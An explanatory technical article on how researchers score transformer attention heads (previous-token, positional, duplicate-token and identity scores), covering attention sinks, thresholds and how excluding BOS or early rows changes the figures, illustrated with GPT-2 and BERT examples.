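# Scoring attention heads for previous-token, positional and duplicate-token attention

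## What an attention pattern shows and what the scores measure

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind BERT, the GPT series and most other language models. Heads move information from one place in a text to another, and training determines which places each head draws on. Some heads follow a very simple rule, such as drawing almost always on the word just before the current one, or on an earlier occurrence of the same word. To find such heads, researchers run the model on some text, measure how much attention each head gives to one kind of target, and average the measurements to get a score. They give high-scoring heads labels such as "previous-token head" or "duplicate-token head".

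Models have too many heads for anyone to inspect them all by eye. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. (L4H11 means head 11 in layer 4, counting both from 0; some papers write 4.11.) In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced browsable pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The pages use HeadVis, Anthropic's tool for viewing attention heads, which first shows a scatter plot of heads arranged by their scores.

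### From tokens to an attention pattern

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a position, counting from 0. At every position the model holds a long vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. An attention head reads the residual stream and computes a query, a key and a value at each position, all of which are shorter vectors. The query belongs to the position that is attending (the query position), and the key belongs to the position that may receive attention (the key position). The value is the content that the head can move from the key position to the query position.

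The dot product of the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, with some scaling, gives a raw score $s_{ij}$. A function called the softmax then turns the raw scores of one query position into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{w \le i} e^{s_{iw}}}$$

The weights for one query position are all positive and sum to 1, so each weight depends on which other positions are available in the text. If a query position can attend to three positions with raw scores of 0, 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. Adding a fourth position with a raw score of 2 lowers the weight on the second position to about 0.44, although its raw score has not changed.

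An attention pattern is the table of all the attention weights for one head on one input. Each row belongs to a query position and each column to a key position. The offset of a cell is its key position minus its query position, so the previous token is at offset -1.

The sum in the formula stops at $w = i$ because GPT-type models apply a causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones. These models learn to predict the next token, and seeing later tokens would reveal the answer. The mask leaves the upper right half of the table empty. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has no causal mask because it learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. A head in BERT can attend to the next token as easily as to the previous one, and the first copy of a repeated word can attend to the second. The mask also gives each row in a GPT-type model a different number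 of cells to attend to. Row 1 has two and row 99 has a hundred, so a weight of 0.5 is an even split in row 1 but 50 times an even split in row 99.

### A six-token example

The example input is "[BOS] the cat saw the cat", where BOS ("beginning of sequence") is a special token that many models place before the text. The weights below are made-up values for a head in a GPT-type model. P marks attention to the previous token, D attention from a repeated token to its earlier copy, and S attention from a position to itself.

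| Query position | 0 [BOS] | 1 the | 2 cat | 3 saw | 4 the | 5 cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 [BOS] | 1.00 S | | | | | |
| 1 the | 0.70 P | 0.30 S | | | | |
| 2 cat | 0.30 | 0.60 P | 0.10 S | | | |
| 3 saw | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.60 P | 0.10 S | | |
| 4 the | 0.20 | 0.20 D | 0.05 | 0.50 P | 0.05 S | |
| 5 cat | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 D | 0.05 | 0.40 P | 0.10 S |

The S cells form the main diagonal, and the P cells form the diagonal just below it. Both stay in the same place whatever the text is. The D cells depend on the words. If the last "cat" is replaced with "dog", the D cell in row 5 is no longer a target.

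Row 0 has only one cell, so its weight is 1.00 for every head in every model, and including it inflates an average over the S cells. In row 1, the previous token is also the BOS token, so the 0.70 there could come from a preference for the previous token or for the start of the text. We can't tell which from the pattern alone.

The D cells depend on what counts as the same token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that tokenisers usually merge a space onto the start of the word that follows it. It gives the example of "Ralph", which can be a single token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. The table treats the two occurrences of "the" as identical. In a model whose tokeniser merges spaces, a "the" directly after BOS may be a different token from the one in mid-sentence, and if so, the D cell in row 4 disappears.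 Anyone scoring heads on natural text has to compare token numbers, because words that look the same may be different tokens.

### BOS and attention sinks

The first column of the example holds a good deal of weight, and in real models it often holds far more. An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that receives much attention whatever the content. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 405B went to the BOS token. They note that researchers had seen the effect in BERT by 2019 and named it a "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing.

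GPT-2 small also has an attention sink at the first position. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) ran the model on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, taken from ordinary prose, mathematics and code. They left out the first three layers and the last, where sinks are weaker. They counted only queries from the second half of each input, because early queries have few positions to attend to and would inflate the figure. On average, 0.563 of the attention went to the first position. Erasing the identity of the first token barely changed this figure (0.561), but giving the first position the position signal of the second cut it to 0.017. In GPT-2, then, the sink depends on the first position's position signal and not on which token is there, so omitting the BOS token does not remove it.

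In other models, the token itself contributes to the sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports swapping the BOS token with the token at position 16 in three models. A sink still formed at the BOS token in its new position, and another formed at the first position, regardless of which token was there.

A model can put a lot of attention on a token with little content because each row of the attention pattern must sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS, its default target. The value vector at BOS was the smallest of those they plotted, so attending there adds almost nothing to the residual stream. However, *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, cites recent work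 in which the attention sink encodes global information about the input and affects what the model produces.

On either view, a head can have a definite function and still put most of its attention on the first position, because its trigger is rare in the text being scored. On a page without apostrophes, the Gemma head would have almost no previous-token attention to measure. Software for scoring heads often lets the user exclude the first position. The *transformer_lens.head_detector* module in TransformerLens, a widely used Python library for studying language models, has one option to exclude attention to BOS and another to exclude attention from each token to itself. The display in Anthropic's *headvis* code release skips row 0 and column 0 when finding the largest weights.

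### The general form of a score

Nearly all the head scores in use come from one recipe. Choose a target set of cells, average the attention in those cells, and repeat over a collection of inputs:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\frac{1}{|T(x)|}\sum_{(i,j)\in T(x)} A^{h}_{ij}(x)$$

Here $h$ is the head, $X$ the collection of inputs, and $T(x)$ the target set on input $x$. The result is a previous-token score when the targets are the P cells, a duplicate-token score when they are the D cells, and an identity score when they are the S cells. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how language models respond to altered input, defines its previous-token and duplicate scores this way. The induction score in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) is likewise the average attention over a chosen set of query and key pairs. The usual measure of sinks also starts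 from this average, with the first column as the target set. Barbero and colleagues count a head as a sink head if the average exceeds 0.3, and about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B meet this threshold.

The score depends on whether one divides the attention in the target cells by the number of those cells, as above, or by the total attention in the table. In the example, the two D cells hold 0.20 each. Their average is 0.20, but their share of the table's total attention (6, since there are six rows) is 0.40/6, or about 0.07. TransformerLens reports the share by default. Both figures are correct, but comparing one with the other would make two identical heads appear to differ threefold.

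Researchers also choose which inputs to score a head on. Luger and colleagues compute their induction score on ordinary text, but they adapted it from a measure that uses synthetic sequences of repeated random tokens. An average score does not show how the attention is spread over the target cells. A head that gives 0.5 to every target cell gets the same score as a head that gives 1.0 to half of them and 0 to the rest, though the second head is probably responding to something that the target set does not describe.

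Each score is a number between 0 and 1. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) observed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such measurements form a continuum, so labelling a head also requires choosing a threshold.

### Why researchers want the labels

The labels are useful mainly because the simple heads are parts of larger mechanisms, called circuits. In the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position. An induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. (In the six-token example, an induction head at the second "the" would attend to the first "cat", one column to the right of the D cell.) Another circuit, in GPT-2 small, performs indirect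 object identification (IOI), such as predicting "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads signal that the name has already occurred. Other heads move this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the heads that copy a name into the output away from "John" and towards "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this circuit through 26 heads, including the previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11 and the duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0. Attention to the current position can matter too. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) identified L4H7 in the same model as an identity head and found that its weights connect it to many later heads.

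### What a score leaves out

A score measures where a head attends, not what it copies from there. The query and key weights determine the attention pattern, while the value and output weights determine what moves along it. Two heads with the same pattern can therefore write entirely different things into the residual stream, and a head can attend strongly to a position while moving almost nothing from it. Elhage and colleagues partly correct for the second problem by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the key position, which measures how much the head moves but not what it moves.

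Wang and colleagues hypothesized that their duplicate-token heads pass on the *position* of a token's earlier copy. Attention patterns on random tokens showed the heads attending to earlier copies, but no attention score can test whether they pass on the position. So Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from altered sentences. Altering the position information did at least 88% as much damage as the same change made further along the circuit, while altering the name but keeping its position did less than 8%. This is good evidence about what the two groups of heads pass on together, though Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not checked the value and output weights of the duplicate-token heads directly.

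A score also doesn't show whether the model uses the head. L0H10 belongs to the IOI circuit and attends from a repeated name to its earlier copy, but it does not stand out on the duplicate-token test with random tokens, so a search that relied on the score alone would have missed it. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's margin in favour of the right name, which is 3.56 for the full model. With L0H1 and L3H0 already removed from the circuit, the margin was 1.66, and removing L0H10 as well lowered it to 0.60.

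A head can also score high on a measure while doing a different job from the one the measure is meant to detect. The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* notes that L9H6 and L9H9, which copy names in the IOI circuit, rank in the top 10% on both standard induction measures, alongside the circuit's actual induction heads. A single head can also do several jobs. Luger and colleagues studied one in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from each line break to an earlier one, from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them, and from the later pieces of a split word to the earlier ones. On text full of dates and long words, much of that attention would go to the previous token, and a previous-token score would count it without showing why the head attends there.

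Because of gaps like these, researchers have moved from observing heads to intervening on them. Kadem and Zheng (2026) call this a paradigm shift in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Interventions are slower and usually need a particular task to measure against. A score needs only a forward pass and a target set, so scoring remains the usual way to choose which heads to intervene on.

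## Measuring attention to a fixed offset

A fixed offset is the simplest target for a head score. Its target cells form one diagonal of the attention pattern, and since 2019 researchers have measured attention along such diagonals by counting, averaging and training an image classifier. These methods mostly give similar results for a head that nearly always attends to the previous token, but they can give very different results for a head that splits its attention. A reported number of previous-token heads therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers measured them.

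### Counting where the largest weight falls

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. They concentrated on the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, which has 6 layers of 8 heads and no causal mask. They called a head "positional" if its largest weight fell on one particular offset at least 90% of the time. In practice the offset was -1 or +1. As a formula, the count for offset $o$ is

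$$\text{count}_o(h) = \frac{1}{|R_o|}\sum_{i \in R_o} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j A^{h}_{ij} = i+o\right]$$

where $R_o$ is the set of query positions that have a token at offset $o$. The bracket equals 1 when the largest weight in row $i$ falls on that token, and 0 otherwise.

Anyone repeating the test has to decide what to include in $R_o$, and the choice matters in short texts. The film subtitles in one of Voita and colleagues' two datasets average 8 tokens a sentence, so one token in eight has no previous token. If those tokens counted as misses, even a perfect previous-token head would score only 87.5%, below the threshold.

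The count doesn't reflect how large the largest weight is. Voita and colleagues measured that as a head's "confidence", the average of its largest weight, excluding attention to the end-of-sentence token. Confidence exceeded 0.8 for every positional head in all three language pairs. The positional heads were also largely the ones that contributed most to the models' predictions. When Voita and colleagues cut one encoder from 48 heads to 17, positional heads were among those left. As they removed more heads, some positional heads began to also track grammatical relations.

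*The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a common score for several kinds of head, describes the 90% rule in two ways, both different from the original. In the introduction, a head qualifies if 90% of its attention lies in a small neighbourhood of the current token. In the review of related work, it qualifies if its largest weight falls on the token immediately before or after in at least 90% of cases. The second description is much closer because the original rule also counts cases, but it omits the requirement that the offset be the same each time. A head that alternated between the previous and the next token would meet the second description but score only 50% on the original count.

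In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) trained a small English–German model and averaged, for each head, the distance from the query position to the largest weight. Most heads stayed close to the query position, and both heads in the first encoder layer stayed within one or two tokens. An average distance can mislead, because a head whose largest weight is always on a neighbouring token has the same average as one whose largest weight is on the query position half the time and two tokens away the other half.

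*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) avoids this problem by plotting how often each offset receives the largest weight across 100 sentences from books. The plots compare a model trained on shuffled text with one that had no position information. The model trained on shuffled text already favoured adjacent tokens in its first layer.

### Averaging the weight on neighbouring tokens

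The alternative to counting is to average the weights themselves:

$$\text{mean}_o(h) = \frac{1}{|R_o|}\sum_{i \in R_o} A^{h}_{i,\,i+o}$$

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) took this approach with the 144 heads of BERT-base. They used 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, each containing two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. BERT's input format puts a special token, [CLS], at the start and another, [SEP], after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues averaged the attention to the previous, current and next tokens.

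Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8 by the paper's numbering, gave more than 50% of their attention to the previous token. Five heads gave more than 50% to the next token, one each in layers 1, 3 and 6 and two in layer 2. Most heads gave little attention to the current token. An even split over 128 tokens would give each less than 1%, so an average of 50% is very high. It is more striking in layers 6 to 8, because more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP].

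The previous token can be an earlier piece of the same word. BERT split about 8% of the words in the data Clark and colleagues used for their grammar tests, so they converted attention between tokens into attention between words. They summed the attention *to* the pieces of a word and averaged the attention *from* them. This lowers the score of a perfect previous-token head. If a word has two pieces, the first attends to the previous word and the second attends to the first piece. After averaging, the word's attention is 0.5 to the previous word and 0.5 to itself.

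### Recognising diagonals as images

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, treated each attention pattern as a picture. They ran versions of BERT-base that had received extra training on particular language tasks, and sorted about 400 of the resulting patterns by hand into five classes:

- vertical, with stripes from attention to special tokens;
- diagonal, from attention to the previous or next token;
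- vertical and diagonal together;
- block, from attention within one of two input sentences;
- heterogeneous, for everything else.

Kovaleva and colleagues then trained a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, to assign the classes. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled patterns, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. They applied the network to up to 1,000 examples from each task. The heterogeneous class made up 32% to 61% of the patterns, depending on the task, and the four regular classes made up the rest.

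This method has no formula or explicit threshold, so the network learns from the hand labels how strong a diagonal has to be. The network classifies one pattern at a time, so the same head can fall into different classes on different inputs. Because the diagonal class covers both neighbours, the method can't separate previous-token heads from next-token heads. It gives a rough count of the types of head in a model, but it is a poor way to pick out heads for a circuit.

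The boundary between "diagonal" and "vertical and diagonal" also depends on the treatment of special tokens. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports that a classifier trained on the same hand-labelled collection had an F1 of 0.81 on the raw weights and 0.74 on "normed" weights, which are adjusted to reduce attention to special tokens. With normed weights, more patterns counted as diagonal and fewer as mixed.

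Purely diagonal heads may be unusual in BERT. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) grouped the 384 heads of BERT-large by the distances at which they attend, without hand labels. One of the four groups was diagonal, but its heads typically had a few vertical stripes too.

### The previous-token score

Research on circuits has mostly used the average. Olsson and colleagues define the previous-token score as the mean of all the entries from token $i$ to token $i-1$. For one text of $n$ tokens, with positions counted from 0, this is

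$$\text{prev}(h) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} A^{h}_{i,\,i-1}$$

They averaged the previous-token score over 10 texts drawn from the models' training distribution. Their two other head measures, for copying and for induction-style attention, use random tokens instead.

Olsson and colleagues also used an average of this kind without setting a threshold. One of their tests examines a later head's weights to see whether it reads what previous-token heads have written. They included all the earlier heads and weighted each by its average attention to the previous token, so a head at 0.6 counted for twice as much as a head at 0.3.

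Yamagiwa and colleagues scored the heads of GPT-2 small with TransformerLens, following Wang and colleagues, who had scored heads on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy. They list ten previous-token heads: L2H2, L2H5, L2H9, L3H2, L3H6, L3H7, L3H8, L4H11, L5H6 and L6H8. Seven of these are missing from Wang and colleagues' diagram of the IOI circuit. The two results need not conflict, because Wang and colleagues were looking only for heads that contribute to one task.

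*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) also found that previous-token heads were common in three small GPT-type models, making up 9, 9 and 14 of the 30 top-ranked heads in each. Each model had exactly one previous-token head with extreme selectivity. The highest was L3H2 in Pythia 160M, at 81,792 times. This figure is presumably relative to the tiny amounts of attention these heads give to other tokens. It can't be relative to an even split, because Pythia models have a maximum context of 2,048 tokens, so a head can give a token at most 2,048 times its even share.

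For some heads, "attends to the previous token" describes the attention pattern almost completely. In a comment accompanying Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a test on two-layer attention-only models. Researchers there replaced a previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token, which recovered 99% of the performance lost when the head is removed. A similarly simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65%.

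#### Reading only the last position

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use a variant that reads a single cell from each sequence. They generated 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 tokens, each with a beginning-of-sequence token followed by random ones. They then averaged the attention from the last token to the one before it:

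$$\text{last}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} A^{h}_{n_k-1,\,n_k-2}(x_k)$$

Here $N$ is 10,000 and $n_k$ is the length of sequence $x_k$. The model had two layers and about 3 million parameters. During training, the score rose for heads 2 and 5 of the first layer. Both heads later became part of an induction circuit.

Because of the causal mask, the last row of a 30-token sequence's attention pattern is identical to row 29 of the pattern for any longer sequence that starts with the same tokens. Hoogland and colleagues' variant therefore amounts to sampling rows 15 to 63, each from a new text. This avoids the earliest rows and prevents any single text from dominating the average. However, the score covers only the first 64 positions, although the model can read 1,024 tokens, so it would not detect a head that attended less to the previous token further into a text.

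### When the count and the average disagree

Suppose that a head in a model without a causal mask reads a 66-token text. At every query position, it gives 0.35 of its attention to the previous token and 0.01 to each of the 65 others. The previous token always gets the largest weight, so the head scores 100% on Voita and colleagues' count. Its average attention to the previous token is 35%, below the 50% threshold that Clark and colleagues used.

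The reverse case is a head that attends to the previous token only under certain conditions. Suppose it gives 0.95 of its attention to the previous token at 80% of query positions, and 0.02 at the other 20%, where nearly all the rest goes to [SEP]. Its average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.76, which is more than double the first head's average. But its count is 80%, so it fails the 90% rule.

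| Head | Weight on previous token | Count | Average | Count at least 90%? | Average above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin but steady | 0.35 always | 100% | 0.35 | yes | no |
| Fixed local window | 0.40 always | 100% | 0.40 | yes | no |
| Switching | 0.95 or 0.02 | 80% | 0.76 | no | yes |

The fixed local window in the table comes from You and colleagues. After finding that most heads attend close to the query position, they built translation models in which every self-attention head had a fixed bell-shaped window, whatever the text. The window was centred on the previous, current or next token, with weights of 0.054, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.054. On English–German, these models scored 30.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 30.0 for ordinary models. Over eight tests with different languages and datasets, they scored at most 1.2 points below ordinary models.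 A head can therefore be useful with an average weight of only 0.40 on the previous token, at least in a model trained around such heads.

The average constrains the count only when it is high. A weight above 0.5 must be the largest in its row, so if the average weight on the previous token is $m$, the share of rows in which that token gets the largest weight is at least $2m - 1$. An average of 0.6 guarantees a count of only 20%, and an average of 0.95 guarantees 90%. Conversely, a count of 100% guarantees almost nothing about the average in a long text, because a weight can be very small and still be the largest in its row.

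The two measures would mostly agree on the heads that Voita and colleagues found. Their positional heads had an average largest weight above 0.8, and at most 10% of those largest weights fell on some other offset. Those exceptions can account for at most 0.1 of the average, so the heads must have given roughly 0.7 or more of their attention to the chosen offset and would have easily passed Clark and colleagues' threshold. The 90% rule worked well on those models because their heads concentrated attention so strongly, but it could accept much weaker heads in other models. Reporting both numbers requires no extra measurements, since both come from the same attention patterns. A high average with a low count suggests that the head is switching between targets.

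### The offset profile

Both measures extend to any offset. Plotting $\text{mean}_o(h)$ against $o$ gives a head's offset profile, which shows whether attention to the previous token stands out from attention to the tokens on either side of it.

*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) gives profiles for every head in BERT-base, computed from 1,800 examples of at most 64 tokens. The procedure aligns the rows so that the query position is at 0, sums the attention at each offset, and divides by how often that offset occurs. Without the division, distant offsets would look weak merely because they are rare. A 64-token text has 63 cells at offset -1 but only one at offset -63.

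A head's attention profile can have a narrow peak, such as 0.9 at offset -1 and almost nothing elsewhere, or a lower peak spread over a broad local window. The fixed heads in You et al. have the broad kind of profile, and the tokens on either side of the centre get more than half as much attention as the centre. Calling such a head a previous-token head describes its peak correctly but leaves out most of its attention.

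An attention sink is harder to recognise because it stays at one position while the offset to it changes from row to row. Suppose every row of a 64-token text puts 0.6 of its attention on the first position. At offset $-k$, only one of the $64 - k$ cells lies in the first column, so the sink adds $0.6/(64-k)$ to the profile. That is about 0.01 at offset -1, 0.02 at offset -32 and 0.6 at offset -63. The profile therefore rises steeply at the most distant offsets, which a reader might mistake for a preference for distant tokens.

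A profile can also show that several heads share a behaviour. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Its clearest previous-token head, L1H1, gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and part of the rest goes to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Most of the other heads in the same layer also attend to the previous token to some degree.

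Bushnaq and colleagues broke the model's weights down into small components and found one in the query weights that was always active. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. The researchers also found weak evidence that these heads copy different parts of the information stored at the previous position. If so, labelling L1H1 as the previous-token head and ignoring the others would miss much of what the layer does with that position.

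*Physics of Language Models* (2023) uses the profile as a baseline in studying GPT-type models trained on sentences from artificial grammars. It finds that different heads depend on distance at different scales, then subtracts each head's average attention at a given distance from the individual weights at that distance. The remaining attention is strongest on tokens that end a grammatical unit and drops sharply one or two tokens to either side. A head can therefore have a clear offset profile and still respond to the structure of the text.

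An offset refers to a position, and in later layers the vector at a position holds much more than the word there. *Telling BERT's full story* also estimates how much each input word contributes to a head's output and compares this with the head's attention. The two match fairly well in the first layers. After four layers, their correlation is below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median correlation is below 0.25. A previous-token head in an early layer mostly copies the previous word, while one in a late layer copies whatever information the model has gathered at that position.

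### Early rows and special tokens

Leaving out certain cells can change a score as much as switching to another measure. With a causal mask, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives $1/(i+1)$ to the previous token in row $i$. Its previous-token score is about 0.25 on an 8-token text, 0.06 on 64 tokens and 0.01 on 512, so on short texts a head with no preference can look like a weak previous-token head. Dropping the first rows or using longer texts removes most of this effect.

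Special tokens affect the count even more than the average. A head in GPT-2 small with a typical attention sink might give 0.56 of its attention to the first position, 0.40 to the previous token and 0.04 to everything else. In a long text its count is close to 0%, because the first position nearly always gets the largest weight. Ignoring the first position raises the count to 100%. The average stays near 0.40 unless the remaining weights are also rescaled to sum to 1, in which case the average rises to about 0.91. Any of these figures could appear in a paper as the same head's attention to the previous token.

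Special tokens may also explain part of a finding about BERT. According to *Telling BERT's full story*, heads in the early layers attend mostly to earlier tokens and heads in the later layers mostly to later ones. German and Arabic versions of the model showed the same trend. The paper concludes that BERT, like a human reader, processes language from left to right. But Clark and colleagues found that early heads often attend to [CLS], which is at the start of the input, and middle heads to [SEP], which is between the two texts and at the end. The description of the attention profiles in *Telling BERT's full story* does not mention excluding these tokens. If they were included, attention to them would shift the profile towards earlier tokens in the early layers and later tokens in the middle layers, even if attention to ordinary words showed no such trend.

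The six-token example from the previous section, "[BOS] the cat saw the cat", shows how much the exclusions can matter. The middle column of figures leaves out the BOS row and column. The last column also rescales each remaining row to sum to 1.

| Offset | All cells | Without BOS | Without BOS, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| -1 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| -2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
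| -3 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| -4 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| -5 | 0.20 | no cells | no cells |

The previous-token score is 0.56, 0.53 or 0.70, depending on how BOS is treated. Rescaling also inflates the average at offset 0. Without BOS, row 1 has only one cell left, so that cell's weight becomes 1.00 and raises the average, as row 0 did before.

The value at offset -5 came entirely from the sink, and those at -2 and -4 came mostly from it. The bump at -3 remains after both exclusions. It comes from the second "the" and the second "cat", which each attend to their own copy three tokens back, so it would move if the text repeated its words at a different distance.

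## Measuring attention to earlier copies of the same token

The distance from a token to its earlier copy varies with the text, so a duplicate-token score cannot use a single offset as its target. Researchers can instead mark every cell of the attention matrix where the token IDs match. They can also build a text in which every copy is the same distance back, which puts all the targets on one diagonal.

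### The score on a repeated random sequence

The sequences that Wang and colleagues used, 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy, are texts of this kind. Every token in the second half has a copy exactly 100 positions earlier, so the duplicate-token score is

$$\text{dup}(h) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=100}^{199} A^{h}_{i,\,i-100}$$

The distance of 100 is the period of the sequence. A table with 200 rows has 100 cells at offset -100, all in the second half of the rows, so averaging that diagonal leaves out the rows that have no earlier copy to attend to. A BOS token would move every position up by one without changing the period.

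Yamagiwa and colleagues averaged the score over 128 sequences, drawing tokens at random from the 20,001 lowest-numbered in the vocabulary. The 100 tokens drawn for the first half of a sequence can include an accidental repeat. This happens in about one sequence in five, and usually to only one pair of tokens, so it hardly affects the average.

Three heads in GPT-2 small stood out: L0H5 at 0.703, L3H0 at 0.660 and L0H1 at 0.133. The next was L7H1 at 0.045, and the tenth scored 0.023. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.007, because rows in the second half have between 101 and 200 cells. The tenth head scored about three times that, which is still too low to call it a duplicate-token head. L0H5, the top scorer, is not in the IOI circuit.

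### The current token and the token after the copy

Two other scores use the same sequences and are easy to confuse with the duplicate-token score. One is the identity score, which Yamagiwa and colleagues average over the whole main diagonal, including the first half:

$$\text{id}(h) = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=0}^{199} A^{h}_{i,i}$$

The other is the induction score. Its target is the token *after* the earlier copy, which is 99 positions back on a sequence with period 100:

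$$\text{ind}(h) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=100}^{199} A^{h}_{i,\,i-99}$$

The duplicate-token and induction diagonals are adjacent, so an off-by-one error in the code would list induction heads as duplicate-token heads. L5H1, which has an induction score of 0.936, provides a simple check. Both scores average over the same 100 rows, and each row sums to 1, so L5H1's duplicate-token score can't exceed 0.064. No head can score high on both with this input. The identity and duplicate-token scores don't conflict in this way, because half of the identity score's rows come before any copy exists.

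The duplicate-token and induction scores both count only exact token matches. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It behaves like an induction head that matches sounds, but their induction score doesn't detect it. A duplicate-token score would likewise miss a head that matched a word to its capitalised form or its plural.

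### Where a head attends when there is no copy

Most tokens in the first half of a repeated random sequence have no earlier copy, so a duplicate-token head attends to its default target there, which could be the current position, the first position, or all available positions.

The duplicate-token score can't separate these cases because it leaves out the first half. Suppose three heads each put 0.70 of their attention on an earlier copy when there is one, and the remaining 0.30 on the default target. When there is no copy, all of their attention goes to the default target.

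| Default target | Duplicate-token score | Identity score | Average attention to first position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| First position | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| All positions evenly | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

All three heads respond to copies in exactly the same way. The top head would look like an identity head if we checked only its identity score, and the middle head would look like it had an attention sink and no other function if we checked only the first column of its attention pattern.

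The current position is a natural default in layer 0, where a head's input contains only the tokens and their positions. If the head's weights give a high raw score to any key with the same token as the query, the current position always matches, and it is the only match when there is no earlier copy. In later layers, each position carries more information, and GPT-2 small also has a strong attention sink at the first position, so that position is a more likely default there.

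A head can also attend to earlier copies of only certain kinds of token. Wang and colleagues found that, on web text, L0H10 attends strongly to the current token, but attends to the earlier copy when the current token is a repeated name. Few randomly drawn tokens are names, which would explain the head's low score on the random-token test.

### Combining the two scores: L0H5

For L0H5, Yamagiwa and colleagues report an identity score of 0.639 and a duplicate-token score of 0.703. These add up to 1.342, which is possible only because the identity score is averaged over all 200 rows and the duplicate-token score over the last 100. Averages over the same rows could not add up to more than 1. The duplicate-token score also can't be a share of all the attention in the table, because half of the rows have no earlier copy, which would limit that share to 0.5.

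We can use the difference in rows to work out what the head does in each half. Yamagiwa and colleagues don't report the halves separately, so the following figures are derived from their two scores. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average attention to the current position in the first and second halves, respectively.

1. The identity score is the average of the two halves, so $(a+b)/2 = 0.639$ and $a + b = 1.278$.
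2. In the second half, 0.703 of the attention goes to the copy, so $b$ is at most $1 - 0.703 = 0.297$.
3. Therefore $a$ is at least $1.278 - 0.297 = 0.981$.
4. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, $b$ is at least 0.278.

L0H5 therefore gives at least 98% of its attention to the current position when the current token has no earlier copy. When there is a copy, the head gives it about 70% and the current position 28% to 30%. The other 99 to 198 positions together get at most 2%, which makes L0H5 a very clean duplicate-token head.

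These are averages, so L0H5 might not split its attention 70 to 30 on every token. A histogram of the 100 cells would show whether it does.

The same steps work for any head scored on two equal halves:

$$2\,\text{id}(h) - 1 \;\le\; b \;\le\; 1 - \text{dup}(h), \qquad a = 2\,\text{id}(h) - b$$

The table applies them to four heads. It also relies on row 0 having only one cell, which keeps $a$ from falling below 0.01.

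| Head | Identity score | Duplicate-token score | To itself, first half | To itself, second half | Elsewhere, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H5 | 0.639 | 0.703 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.28–0.30 | 0.00–0.02 |
| L0H1 | 0.918 | 0.133 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.00–0.03 |
| L1H11 | 0.900 | 0.030 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.80–0.97 | 0.00–0.17 |
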